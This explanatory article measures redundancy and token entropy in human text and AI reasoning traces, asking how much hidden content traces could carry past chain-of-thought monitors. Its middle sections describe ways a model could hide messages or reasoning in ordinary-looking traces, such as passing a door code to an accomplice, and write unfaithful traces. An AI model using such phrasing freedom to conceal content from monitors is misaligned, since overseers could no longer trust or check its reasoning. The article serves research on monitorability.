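# How redundant AI reasoning traces are, and how much hidden content they could carry

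## What redundancy means, from printed English to reasoning traces

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. It writes all its text, including the trace, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that averages four to five characters in English. People and other AI systems read traces to check what a model is doing. Much of what they read looks redundant, which raises the question of whether traces could be shorter and whether the spare text could carry content that readers do not see.

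"Redundant" can mean at least three different things here, and a small example pulls them apart. Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of 12, a school needs 40 pens, and someone asks a model how many packs the school should buy. The model might write something like this (the trace is invented):

> Okay, the school needs 40 pens and each pack holds 12. So 40 / 12 is about 3.33. Three packs would give 36, which is not enough. Wait, let me check that: 3 × 12 = 36, yes. So the school needs 4 packs.

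Some of this text is predictable. A reader can supply the number that follows "3 × 12 =" and the letters missing from "not enou". Information theorists call this predictability statistical redundancy.

Some of the wording is a free choice. The trace could have opened with "We need 40 pens, and they come in packs of 12" and meant the same. Phrasing freedom is the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the meaning is known.

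Some of the text is also deletable, meaning the model would give the same final answer without it. The sentence that begins with "Wait" is probably deletable.

These properties coincide less often than one might expect. Few readers would have predicted "Wait" at that point, yet the model could probably do without it. A reader who can multiply predicts the first "36" with near certainty, but the model may need it in the text to compare it with 40. (It probably doesn't for a sum this small, but probably would for a long multiplication.) Predictability and free choice are nearly opposites, because the writer has no choice to make where only one continuation is plausible. A hidden message consists of choices, so changing the "36" to encode part of one would produce a visible mistake, whereas the opening "Okay" could have been "So" or "Right" without anyone noticing.

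### Why people read traces

A monitor is a person or model that reads traces to find unwanted plans or behaviour. Monitoring can help because a system that reasons in human language may write down an intention to misbehave before acting on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in monitoring alongside their existing safety methods. They also warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor traces may be fragile.

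The monitor is now often another AI system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text that the other agent uses to plan them. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the reviewer is meant to catch mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies.

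Recent measurements give some reason to worry about how long this will work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI, which tests frontier models before their release, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how far it can control what its trace contains. OpenAI's researchers call both proxies imperfect, but they expect traces to become less useful to monitors as models scale up. The second proxy bears on redundancy because a model with a lot of control over its trace could in principle exploit whatever freedom the text offers.

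### Surprisal, entropy and redundancy

The surprisal of a symbol is the information that the symbol carries when it occurs. If the symbol had probability $p$, its surprisal is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, an event with a chance of one in eight carries 3, and a certainty carries none. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might have come next:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

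Suppose a language has four letters, A, B, C and D, which occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average, weighted by how often each letter occurs, is 1.75 bits. This average can be read as a file size, because a code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 will store a long text in 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no other code can use fewer.

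If all four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the most that four letters can carry. Statistical redundancy is the share of that maximum which the language loses by being predictable:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2(\text{number of symbols})}$$

Here it is 1 − 1.75/2, or 12.5 percent.

If we add a rule that every letter appears twice in a row, the letter frequencies stay the same, so counting single letters still gives 1.75 bits per letter. But the second letter of each pair is certain once the first is known, so the true entropy is 0.875 bits per letter and the redundancy is 56 percent. Counting single letters misses redundancy that comes from patterns across several letters, and most of the redundancy of English comes from such patterns.

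The same toy language shows where phrasing freedom sits. Drop the doubling rule and suppose instead that A and B are synonyms. The text still has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter, but part of that is now uncertainty about meaning (is it A-or-B, C, or D?) and part is uncertainty about which synonym the writer picked. Since the text settles the meaning, the two parts add up exactly:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

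Of the 1.75 bits of entropy, the meaning accounts for 1.06 and the choice of synonym for 0.69. A writer who wanted to conceal something would have to use the 0.69 bits. The difference between 1.75 bits and the maximum of 2 is the statistical redundancy. Those 0.25 bits can't hide anything, because they measure choices that the language has already ruled out. If a language gains synonyms while its meanings stay equally uncertain, its entropy rises, so its statistical redundancy over the same alphabet falls, even though a reader might well call the result wordier.

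This calculation is much harder for real text. There is no agreed list of meanings, and a monitor might notice a writer who picked synonyms in unusual proportions, so the amount someone could safely hide depends on the monitor as well as the text. The equation has no term for deletable text. Whether a model still reaches its answer without a given sentence depends on the model, and the only way to find out is to remove the sentence.

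### Shannon's guessing game

The classic measurement of the redundancy of English comes from Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon began with a series of approximations, each taking in a longer stretch of text. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the entropy would be $\log_2 26$, or 4.70 bits per letter. Accounting for how common each letter is, such as E being common and Q rare, lowers it to 4.14. Shannon then used tables of letter pairs. A pair of neighbouring letters carries 7.70 bits on average, and the first letter accounts for 4.14 of them, so the second adds 3.56 once the first is known. The same subtraction for triples, 11.0 minus 7.7, gives 3.3.

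| What the estimate takes into account | Bits per letter | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 equally likely letters | 4.70 | 0% |
| Frequencies of single letters | 4.14 | 12% |
| Pairs of letters | 3.56 | 24% |
| Triples of letters | 3.3 | 30% |
| Frequencies of whole words | 2.62 | 44% |
| Stretches of about eight letters | 2.3 | 51% |

The last column applies the formula for $R$ to Shannon's figures. Shannon trusted the value for triples less than the earlier ones because the available table left out triples that run from one word into the next. No tables existed for longer stretches. The figure for words rests on a rough rule that the $n$th most common word makes up about $0.1/n$ of running text, which gives 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 per letter at an average of 4.5 letters a word.

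Counting could not go much further, since the number of possible sequences multiplies by 26 or 27 with every added letter. Shannon's way round this was to notice that anyone who speaks English already has an enormous knowledge of its statistics and can put it to use without being able to state it. So the experiment asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After a wrong guess the subject learned the correct letter and moved on to the next. Shannon wrote a dash under each letter that the subject guessed correctly and copied out the others. The passage began like this:

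```
THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT
----ROO------NOT-V-----I---
```

The subject correctly guessed 89 of the passage's 129 letters (spaces included), or 69 percent. The misses cluster at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible. Once "ROO" was in place, the subject guessed the M and the entire next word without help.

Shannon called the second line the reduced text and observed that it contains exactly as much information as the first. If the subject had a twin who always made the same guess in the same situation, the twin could restore the entire passage from the reduced text alone. At every point the twin would know just what the subject had known, so the twin's own guess would be right wherever the reduced text has a dash, and the twin would copy the letter wherever it has one. Two copies of such a predictor, one at each end of a telegraph line,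 could transmit English by sending only the reduced text.

Deleting steps from a reasoning trace is very different from dropping letters from printed English. Shannon's missing letters can be left out because the twin at the other end will restore them. When researchers cut a sentence from a trace and the model still answers correctly, nobody restores the sentence, and doing so may be impossible. For example, no twin would guess a stray remark halfway through the pens problem, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

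To convert guesses into bits, Shannon changed the experiment so that the subject kept guessing until the right letter came up. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess 79 times, two guesses 8 times, three guesses 3 times, and more than five guesses only 8 times. The number of guesses gives each letter a rank from 1 to 27, and the frequencies of these ranks give upper and lower bounds on the entropy.

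Suppose, to simplify, that a perfect guesser gets 80 percent of letters on the first try and the other 20 percent on the second. If every letter has two possibilities with 80/20 odds, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter, the highest that fits this record. The record would be the same if 60 percent of the letters were certain and the other 40 percent were fair coin tosses, since the guesser would get half of the tosses right on the first try. The entropy would then be only 0.4 bits per letter, the lowest that fits. The true value must lie between the two.

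Shannon took a hundred random samples of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and ran a similar test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 or so letters and guessed right the first time in 80 cases out of 100. The bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which Shannon summarized as on the order of one bit, with a redundancy of roughly 75 percent.

The figure has lasted well for one based on so little data. Knowing more letters cannot raise the true entropy, so the rise in the measured upper bound from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six must be sampling error. The lower bound also strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, which no human is, but rough calculations persuaded Shannon that slack elsewhere in the bound more than made up for this. The percentage is even less precise. If each character carries one bit out of a possible 4.76 for a 27-symbol alphabet,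 the redundancy is 79 percent, which is why some later authors quote Shannon's result as 80 percent rather than 75.

### A language model takes over the guessing

Language models are also trained to predict the next piece of text, so a model can take the human subject's place. A model has a large advantage because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives the surprisal of the actual token directly, while a person offers only a guess or at best a ranking. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) did this with four fairly small models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. Three were public models with one to eight billion parameters, and the researchers trained the fourth. The text included web pages, Wikipedia, news, stories and poems.

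What the procedure yields is a code length: the average number of bits that the text would take up if one compressed it using the model's probabilities. It can't be lower than the true entropy. If the text really follows probabilities $p$ and the model assigns $q$, the average code length is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i = H + \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and the last sum, the price of using the wrong probabilities, is never negative. In the four-letter language, a model that gave every letter a probability of 1/4 would spend 2 bits on each, 0.25 more than necessary. A better model brings the figure down towards $H$ and never below it. This means the method has a ceiling but no floor: some of what looks like uncertainty in a text may be pattern that the model failed to pick up.

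At 100 characters of context the code lengths fell within Shannon's bounds, so the estimate has changed little in seventy-five years, even with models replacing human guessers. Scheibner and colleagues' new finding is that in web text the code length was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a floor, whereas Shannon took the entropy to be levelling off at around 100 letters. Beyond 1,000 characters three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, which makes it more likely that the decline comes from the text than from any one model. The researchers also ran a check that involves no model, measuring how much one character reveals about another at a distance. Most of the dependence disappears within five to ten characters, but a small amount persists over thousands.

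With more context, a growing fraction of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. These tokens accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy, and a slow decline among the other tokens accounted for the rest. Free choices in a long text are therefore unevenly spread. Many positions allow almost no choice, and an average in bits per character doesn't show which positions allow more. For the same reason, finding room for hidden content in reasoning traces requires separate token-by-token measurements of those traces.

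Code length also varied by genre. Poems had clearly longer codes than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their curve seemed to reach a real plateau. Shannon noticed something similar in people, who scored somewhat worse on poetry, newspapers and scientific writing than on ordinary literary prose. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the difference comes from the poems themselves or from how much poetry was in the models' training data.

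Reasoning traces are written by machines, and the little evidence that exists suggests that machine prose is slightly more predictable than human prose. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for long-form prose by GPT-5, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, compared essays by 18 models with a corpus of American English and also found the models' writing more predictable. But the first difference is tiny, and Scharringhausen's figure for human writing, 0.72 bits per *word*, is so far below every other estimate that only the direction of that comparison is useful.

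Comparing redundancy percentages across studies requires care because they depend on the alphabet. A text with exactly one bit per character is 79 percent redundant with Shannon's 27 symbols, and 85 percent redundant with the 93 characters that Scheibner and colleagues allowed, which included capitals, digits and punctuation. One of their models had a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and averaged 4.79 characters of web text per token. The same text is 71 percent redundant when measured in those tokens. Bits per character are a safer unit for comparisons.

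### Where the redundancy might come from

None of this explains why English carries about one bit per character. Spelling and grammar must account for part of it, but they work over short distances, and the decline continues for thousands of characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that much of the explanation is how meaning is organised in a text. A story has a main idea, a few episodes develop it, each episode has its own parts, and so on down to single words. Whatever comes next has to fit at every level.

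They first measured a large language model's average surprisal across 925 stories from Reddit, which was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. Scheibner and colleagues counted about four characters per token in narrative text, so this is roughly 0.9 bits per character, which agrees with Shannon's estimate.

Then they built a deliberately crude model of structure. It cuts a text of $N$ tokens into at most $K$ pieces by placing $K-1$ dividers at random, with every arrangement equally likely. (With three tokens and one divider there are four arrangements, two of which leave the text whole.) It then cuts each piece the same way, stopping when a piece is a single token or a cut leaves it undivided, which produces a random tree. The entropy of these random trees grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on $K$ and is about 2.5 nats per token for $K = 4$.

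That is very close to 2.56. The researchers chose $K$ independently of this comparison, by having a language model divide real stories into coherent chunks, level by level, and comparing the chunk sizes with those in the random trees. The best fit was 4, which some of the researchers had already proposed in earlier work on how people remember stories. When they did the same for other kinds of writing, the best value was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people, and 6 for modern poetry. The measured surprisal rose in the same order and stayed close to the predictions.

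The agreement is striking but hard to interpret. A tree in this model records only the sizes of the pieces, not the words in them, so two texts with identical trees could have no vocabulary in common. It isn't obvious why the uncertainty about a text's tree should match the uncertainty about its words. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out word choice and syntax, that language models produced both the surprisal figures and the trees, and that one value of $K$ for a whole genre is a coarse approximation. The theory puts four genres in the right order, which is decent evidence that structure and predictability are correlated but weaker evidence that predictability comes from structure.

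The researchers did not test whether the account extends to reasoning traces. If it does, a trace that works through a single small problem in short steps would probably resemble the children's stories more than the poems, being highly predictable and leaving little to choose. But the theory can't divide the remaining choice into meaning and wording, so it gives no estimate of how freely the trace could be phrased.

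### Three kinds of concealed or unreadable content

A model could use its trace for something other than open reasoning in several ways, which place quite different demands on the text. The distinctions here follow *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

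Hidden messaging means using ordinary-looking text to conceal information the model already has. Suppose a model's instructions contain a four-digit door code. The model writes a trace about packs of pens, and an accomplice who knows what to look for recovers the code from it, while other readers see only a trace about pens. Hiding the code lets the model pass it on but doesn't help it work anything out.

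In encoded reasoning, the model reasons in a form that a reader cannot follow and does not disguise it as ordinary text. It might use strings of characters that mean nothing to anyone else to work out the number of packs, then give the answer, 4. A monitor could not reconstruct the steps, but it would immediately detect that the text was unreadable and could raise an alarm for that reason alone.

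Hidden reasoning combines the two difficulties. The trace reads as arithmetic about pens while the model uses it to solve some other problem, such as finding the shortest route through six towns. The model hides each partial result in the text about pens and reads it back for the next step. Schulz and colleagues call this steganographic reasoning, and they call hidden messaging steganographic messaging.

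A trace can be unfaithful without containing hidden information. If a model chooses 4 because the question hinted at it and then writes out a division that gives 4, the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Other papers use the same terms differently, so their results are easy to misread. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use "encoded reasoning" for steps that hide information in text that *seems* interpretable, which is nearly the reverse of the usage above. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* extends "hidden reasoning" to include computation that happens in a model's internal activations and never reaches the text.

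Hidden messaging and hidden reasoning are both limited by how freely the model can vary its phrasing, because the text still has to pass for an ordinary trace. Encoded reasoning doesn't have this limit, since it doesn't have to look normal. Hidden reasoning also requires the model to read its concealed results back and compute with them. Measuring entropy can't show whether the model can do this, so a trace with ample room for a hidden message could still be useless for hidden reasoning.

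## Where the uncertainty in a reasoning trace lies

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of those probabilities measures the model's uncertainty at that position, given the question and everything it has written so far. Many researchers calculate entropy with natural logarithms, which gives the result in nats rather than bits. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats of entropy. Entropy is a property of the position rather than the word written there. The word "So" may be nearly certain at one point in a trace and one of ten plausible options at another.

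The probabilities also depend on a setting called the temperature. The model gives each token a raw score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities like this:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at the end of a sentence a model gives "So" a probability of 0.7, "Wait" 0.2 and "Thus" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy drops to 0.35. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. An entropy figure for a trace therefore means little unless the reader knows the temperature used to calculate it.

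### Half the tokens are almost certain

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured token entropy in Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters. The model generated more than a million tokens at temperature 1 while working on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. At 50.64 percent of positions the entropy was below 0.01 nats, meaning one token had a probability of at least 99.8 percent. Only 20 percent of positions had more than 0.672 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

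In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same lopsided distribution in 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

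Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. It was highest for words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". It was lowest for word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found high entropy at "first", "because" and "however", and noticed that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high.

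Connective tokens are words and marks that join steps rather than state content. The word lists don't quite show that these tokens make up the uncertain part of a trace, because a word can have high average uncertainty and still fill only a few of the uncertain positions. Guan and colleagues did look at which tokens were most frequent among the most uncertain fifth, and found mainly transition words. But their picture leaves out everything that isn't a complete English word, including numbers and symbols.

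Which words are uncertain also varies with training. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained models to decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. After reinforcement learning alone, the uncertain tokens were generic connectors such as "but" and "because". When the model was first trained on explanations written by people, the uncertain tokens were much more often task-specific words.

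Wang and colleagues also tested whether the uncertain positions matter for reaching the right answer. They set one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest, then varied each while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the uncertain positions improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could make the output nonsensical.

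Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Halving the temperature turns a probability of 99.9 percent into 99.9999 percent, so it can hardly affect a position that is already near-certain. Doubling the temperature turns 99.9 percent into about 97 percent if there is one rival token, so the model slips at one such position in 33 instead of one in 1,000. A long derivation is unlikely to stay correct at that rate. But the experiment does confirm that in the near-certain half of a trace, a departure from the expected token tends to be an error rather than another way of saying the same thing.

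The researchers call the uncertain tokens "forks" because different choices can lead the reasoning down different paths. Most of these forks seem to exist before a language model is trained to reason. A common form of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model this way and had the finished model answer questions from six mathematics benchmarks. They then measured how uncertain the base and finished models each were at every position in those answers, and marked the most uncertain fifth for each model. The two sets overlapped by 86.67 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Training changed the entropy most, usually raising it, at positions where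 the base model was already uncertain.

Given the text of a trace, the base model is uncertain in nearly the same places, though it might not have written the same trace itself. The researchers suggest that this pattern comes from learning to imitate fluent human writing, which fixes most tokens and leaves a minority open.

Most of the learning also seems to come from the few uncertain tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 percent on the 2025 AIME when training updates used only the most uncertain fifth of tokens, compared with 45.6 percent when they used all tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from using only the uncertain fifth, but did much worse when updates used only the other four fifths.

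### What the uncertain tokens are uncertain about

High entropy just before "Wait" could mean that the model might or might not check its work, or that it will check either way but might equally have written "Hmm". Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) offer a way to decompose such uncertainty in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*

Start with a fixed list of connective tokens, and let $s$ be their combined probability at some position. One can then treat the next token as the outcome of two steps: whether it is a connective, and which token it is within its group. Let $q_a$ be the probability of connective $a$ given that a connective comes next, and $r_c$ the probability of token $c$ given that something else does. Then $p_a = s\,q_a$ and $p_c = (1-s)\,r_c$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the connectives contribute

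$$-\sum_a s\,q_a(\ln s + \ln q_a) = -s\ln s + sH_S$$

to the entropy, where $H_S$ is the entropy of the $q_a$. The remaining tokens contribute $-(1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)H_C$ by the same steps, where $H_C$ is the entropy of the $r_c$. Adding the two gives

$$H = H_b(s) + sH_S + (1-s)H_C$$

with $H_b(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$. The term $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, $H_S$ is the uncertainty about which connective, and $H_C$ is the uncertainty about which other token, which Papamichalis and Ruane call content.

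In the trace about packs of pens, the model might give the first word after "which is not enough." these probabilities: 0.25 each for "So" and "Wait", 0.45 for "Four" and 0.05 for "The". Connectives then have a combined probability of one half, so $H_b$ is 0.69 nats. "So" and "Wait" are equally likely, so $H_S$ is also 0.69. "Four" is nine times as likely as "The", so $H_C$ is 0.33. Weighting $H_S$ and $H_C$ by one half each gives a total of 0.69 + 0.35 + 0.16, or 1.20 nats.

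If "give", "make" and "hold" are equally likely after "Three packs would" and nothing else is possible, the total entropy is 1.10 nats, all of it content entropy. The position before "So" or "Wait" has more total entropy, but this one has more than three times as much content entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane proved that such reversals occur across a range of probabilities, not just in contrived cases, which is a problem for any method that picks out important tokens by their total entropy.

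The split sorts tokens by a word list, not by meaning, as Papamichalis and Ruane state explicitly, so neither $H_S$ nor $H_C$ measures how much freedom the model has in phrasing. In the example, "give", "make" and "hold" all mean the same thing, while the choice between "So" and "Wait" might decide whether the model checks its work.

They applied it to thirteen models of up to three billion parameters, using a list of 71 connectives plus punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. They counted mathematical operators as content. Some measurements used reference solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and others used the models' own traces. R1-Distill-1.5B in the table is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and MATH-500 is a set of harder competition problems.

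| Model and text | Mean entropy, nats per token | Whether a connective comes next | Which connective | Which other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reference solutions | 2.89 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reference solutions | 0.49 | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reference solutions | 0.71 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, reference solutions | 0.79 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% |
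| R1-Distill-1.5B, own traces, GSM8K | 0.56 | 20.3% | 17.5% | 62.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, own traces, MATH-500 | 0.45 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 61.2% |

Papamichalis and Ruane then took the most uncertain fifth of positions and measured the share where the two connective terms together exceeded the content term. The share was 0 to 3 percent in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of general language models, and 26 to 41 percent in models with extra mathematical training or training on reasoning traces. Connectives are therefore a large part of the uncertainty in these traces, but the content term is still larger at most of the uncertain positions.

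The older models differ from the newer ones in too many ways for that contrast to show much about reasoning, so a comparison within one family is more informative. On the same reference solutions, the share was 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 27.6 percent for its math version, and 41.4 percent after that version was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Ordinary instruction tuning of the math version lowered the share slightly, so the rise seems to come from learning to write traces. But these are released models, not a controlled experiment, and each release may have changed other things.

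The percentages also depend heavily on the word list. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 common function words to it, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, the content share of entropy in R1-Distill-1.5B's own GSM8K traces fell from 62 to 31 percent. For one Pythia model, the share of uncertain positions dominated by listed words rose from 0.4 to 28.9 percent. Comparing models with the same list is reasonably safe, but there is no single correct figure for the share of a trace's uncertainty that comes from connectives.

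### Connectives steer, but few uncertain tokens plan

The choice of connective in R1-Distill-1.5B's traces affects the text that follows. Papamichalis and Ruane placed different connectives at the same point in a trace, let the model continue, and recorded the first content token after each one. Knowing the connective reduced uncertainty about that token by 0.81 nats (1.16 bits), which is more than the average entropy of a token in the same model's traces.

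Some of the measured effect surely comes from grammar, since "because" and "however" call for different next words even in the same argument. The measure also understates the effect in one way, because it misses anything that shows up after the next content token. The result is still good evidence against treating all connectives as interchangeable. Replacing "So" with "Wait" would probably change what the model writes next, though replacing it with "Thus" may be harmless.

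Steering the next word is very different from choosing a strategy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured strategy choice more directly in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (led by a different Wang). They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in the phrases they kept, such as "let's consider the case", as a planning token.

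Most planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, but they made up less than 10 percent of that group. The researchers attribute much of the rest to variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the overall approach.

That would be an important result for hidden content, because hidden messages depend on variation in phrasing, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers did not count how much of the remainder was phrasing and how much was calculation. They also describe their list of planning phrases as precise but not exhaustive. Because their rule looks for phrases of three to five tokens, it would miss a lone "Wait" that begins a real change of plan. The true share of high-entropy tokens used for planning is probably above 10 percent, but planning would be their main use only if the list were very incomplete.

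### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning can leave the pattern of uncertain positions mostly intact and still reduce the total. Suppose a model chooses "So" with probability 0.8 and "Wait" with probability 0.2, an entropy of 0.50 nats. If attempts containing "So" succeed more often, an update might raise its probability to 0.87, which lowers the entropy to 0.39. If attempts containing "Wait" do better and the same size of update favours that token, its probability rises to 0.29 and the entropy goes up to 0.60. For small changes $\Delta z_j$ in the raw scores, the general rule is

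$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{j \sim p}(\ln p_j, \Delta z_j)$$

The covariance is positive when training raises the scores of tokens that were already likely, and entropy then falls.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the covariance stays positive for most of training, so training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. Across the eleven models they tested, from four families, entropy fell by 73 percent in the first 200 updates, a drop researchers call entropy collapse. Those updates made up about a twelfth of the run and produced 76 percent of the models' eventual gains.

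The relation between entropy and performance followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the score on test problems, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each case. The quantity $e^H$ can be read as the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty. On this account, a model raises its score by reducing its uncertainty, and the score stops rising at $b - a$, when $e^H$ reaches one and only one option remains.

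The curve describes training with no attempt to keep entropy up, but such attempts work. Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the tokens that contributed most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in a training library's documentation, one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than in ordinary training, once entropy there had levelled off. A 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2.

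Later work traces much of the collapse to details of training, especially clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the upper limit is 20 percent of the current probability, a token at 80 percent can rise to 96 percent, but one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, so rare alternatives have little chance to catch up. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that loosening the upper limit made entropy recover late in training. The lower limit restricts how quickly unsuccessful tokens lose probability. Tightening it to 10 percent made entropy rise throughout training, while limits of 20 percent or more drove entropy towards zero, and accuracy suffered at both extremes.

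*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that entropy rose without clipping, but the experiment used random rewards and one of the models became unstable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* used a looser upper clipping limit, which probably helps explain why the uncertain positions became more uncertain during training.

The 2026 papers treat entropy more as something to control. *STARE* (2026) notes that a higher sampling temperature only delays entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) attributes the collapse to an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and those that lower it, and its method rescales them to restore balance. The method in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) makes entropy follow a curve chosen in advance. Low-entropy traces are therefore a common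 but not inevitable result of reinforcement learning, and developers have considerable control over how much uncertainty a finished model keeps.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that when entropy falls, the model may be making fewer mistakes, expressing itself less redundantly, or abandoning correct ways to solve the problem. The fall alone doesn't show which of these happened, and only a loss of alternative wordings would directly reduce the freedom of phrasing that a hidden message could use.

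Evidence is mixed on whether responses become less varied as entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links falling entropy to less varied responses and poorly calibrated confidence. But Wang, Xu and colleagues found that token entropy fell mainly because routine steps became more predictable, while the variety of planning phrases eventually grew. They measured that variety by counting phrases across many outputs, so it could also have grown because models learned to match strategies to problems, leaving little variation in strategy on any one problem.

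Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, computed both the entropy at each token and the entropy of the final answers over 32 attempts at each question. The two can move in different directions, because a model may be uncertain about its wording on every attempt and still always reach the same answer.

Papamichalis and Ruane tried to measure directly which part of the entropy training removes. In a pair of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model, entropy fell by 0.13 nats, and about 90 percent of the decline was in content. The result is only suggestive, because the decline fell short of the 0.15-nat threshold they had set beforehand. If it holds up, training mostly removes uncertainty about what comes next within an argument and has little effect on the choice of connectives.

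### Traces compared with human writing

R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 0.56 and 0.45 nats per token in its own traces, or 0.81 and 0.65 bits. Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits, in stories from Reddit, so the traces look about five times more predictable than human prose.

That comparison is unfair in several ways. Stories and solutions to arithmetic problems are different kinds of writing. The figures also measure different quantities, average entropy for traces and average surprisal for stories. These agree when a model samples text from its own probabilities, but they can differ when someone else writes the text. If a model expects "So" with probability 0.99 and "Hence" with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats. If a person then writes "Hence", the surprisal is 4.6 nats.

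A better comparison uses one model, one measure and one set of problems. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-1.5B's entropy averaged 0.79 nats on human-written reference solutions and 0.56 on its own traces, about 30 percent lower. The entropy was even lower when the model generated those traces, because it sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while Papamichalis and Ruane computed the entropy from the unadjusted probabilities, which correspond to a temperature of 1.

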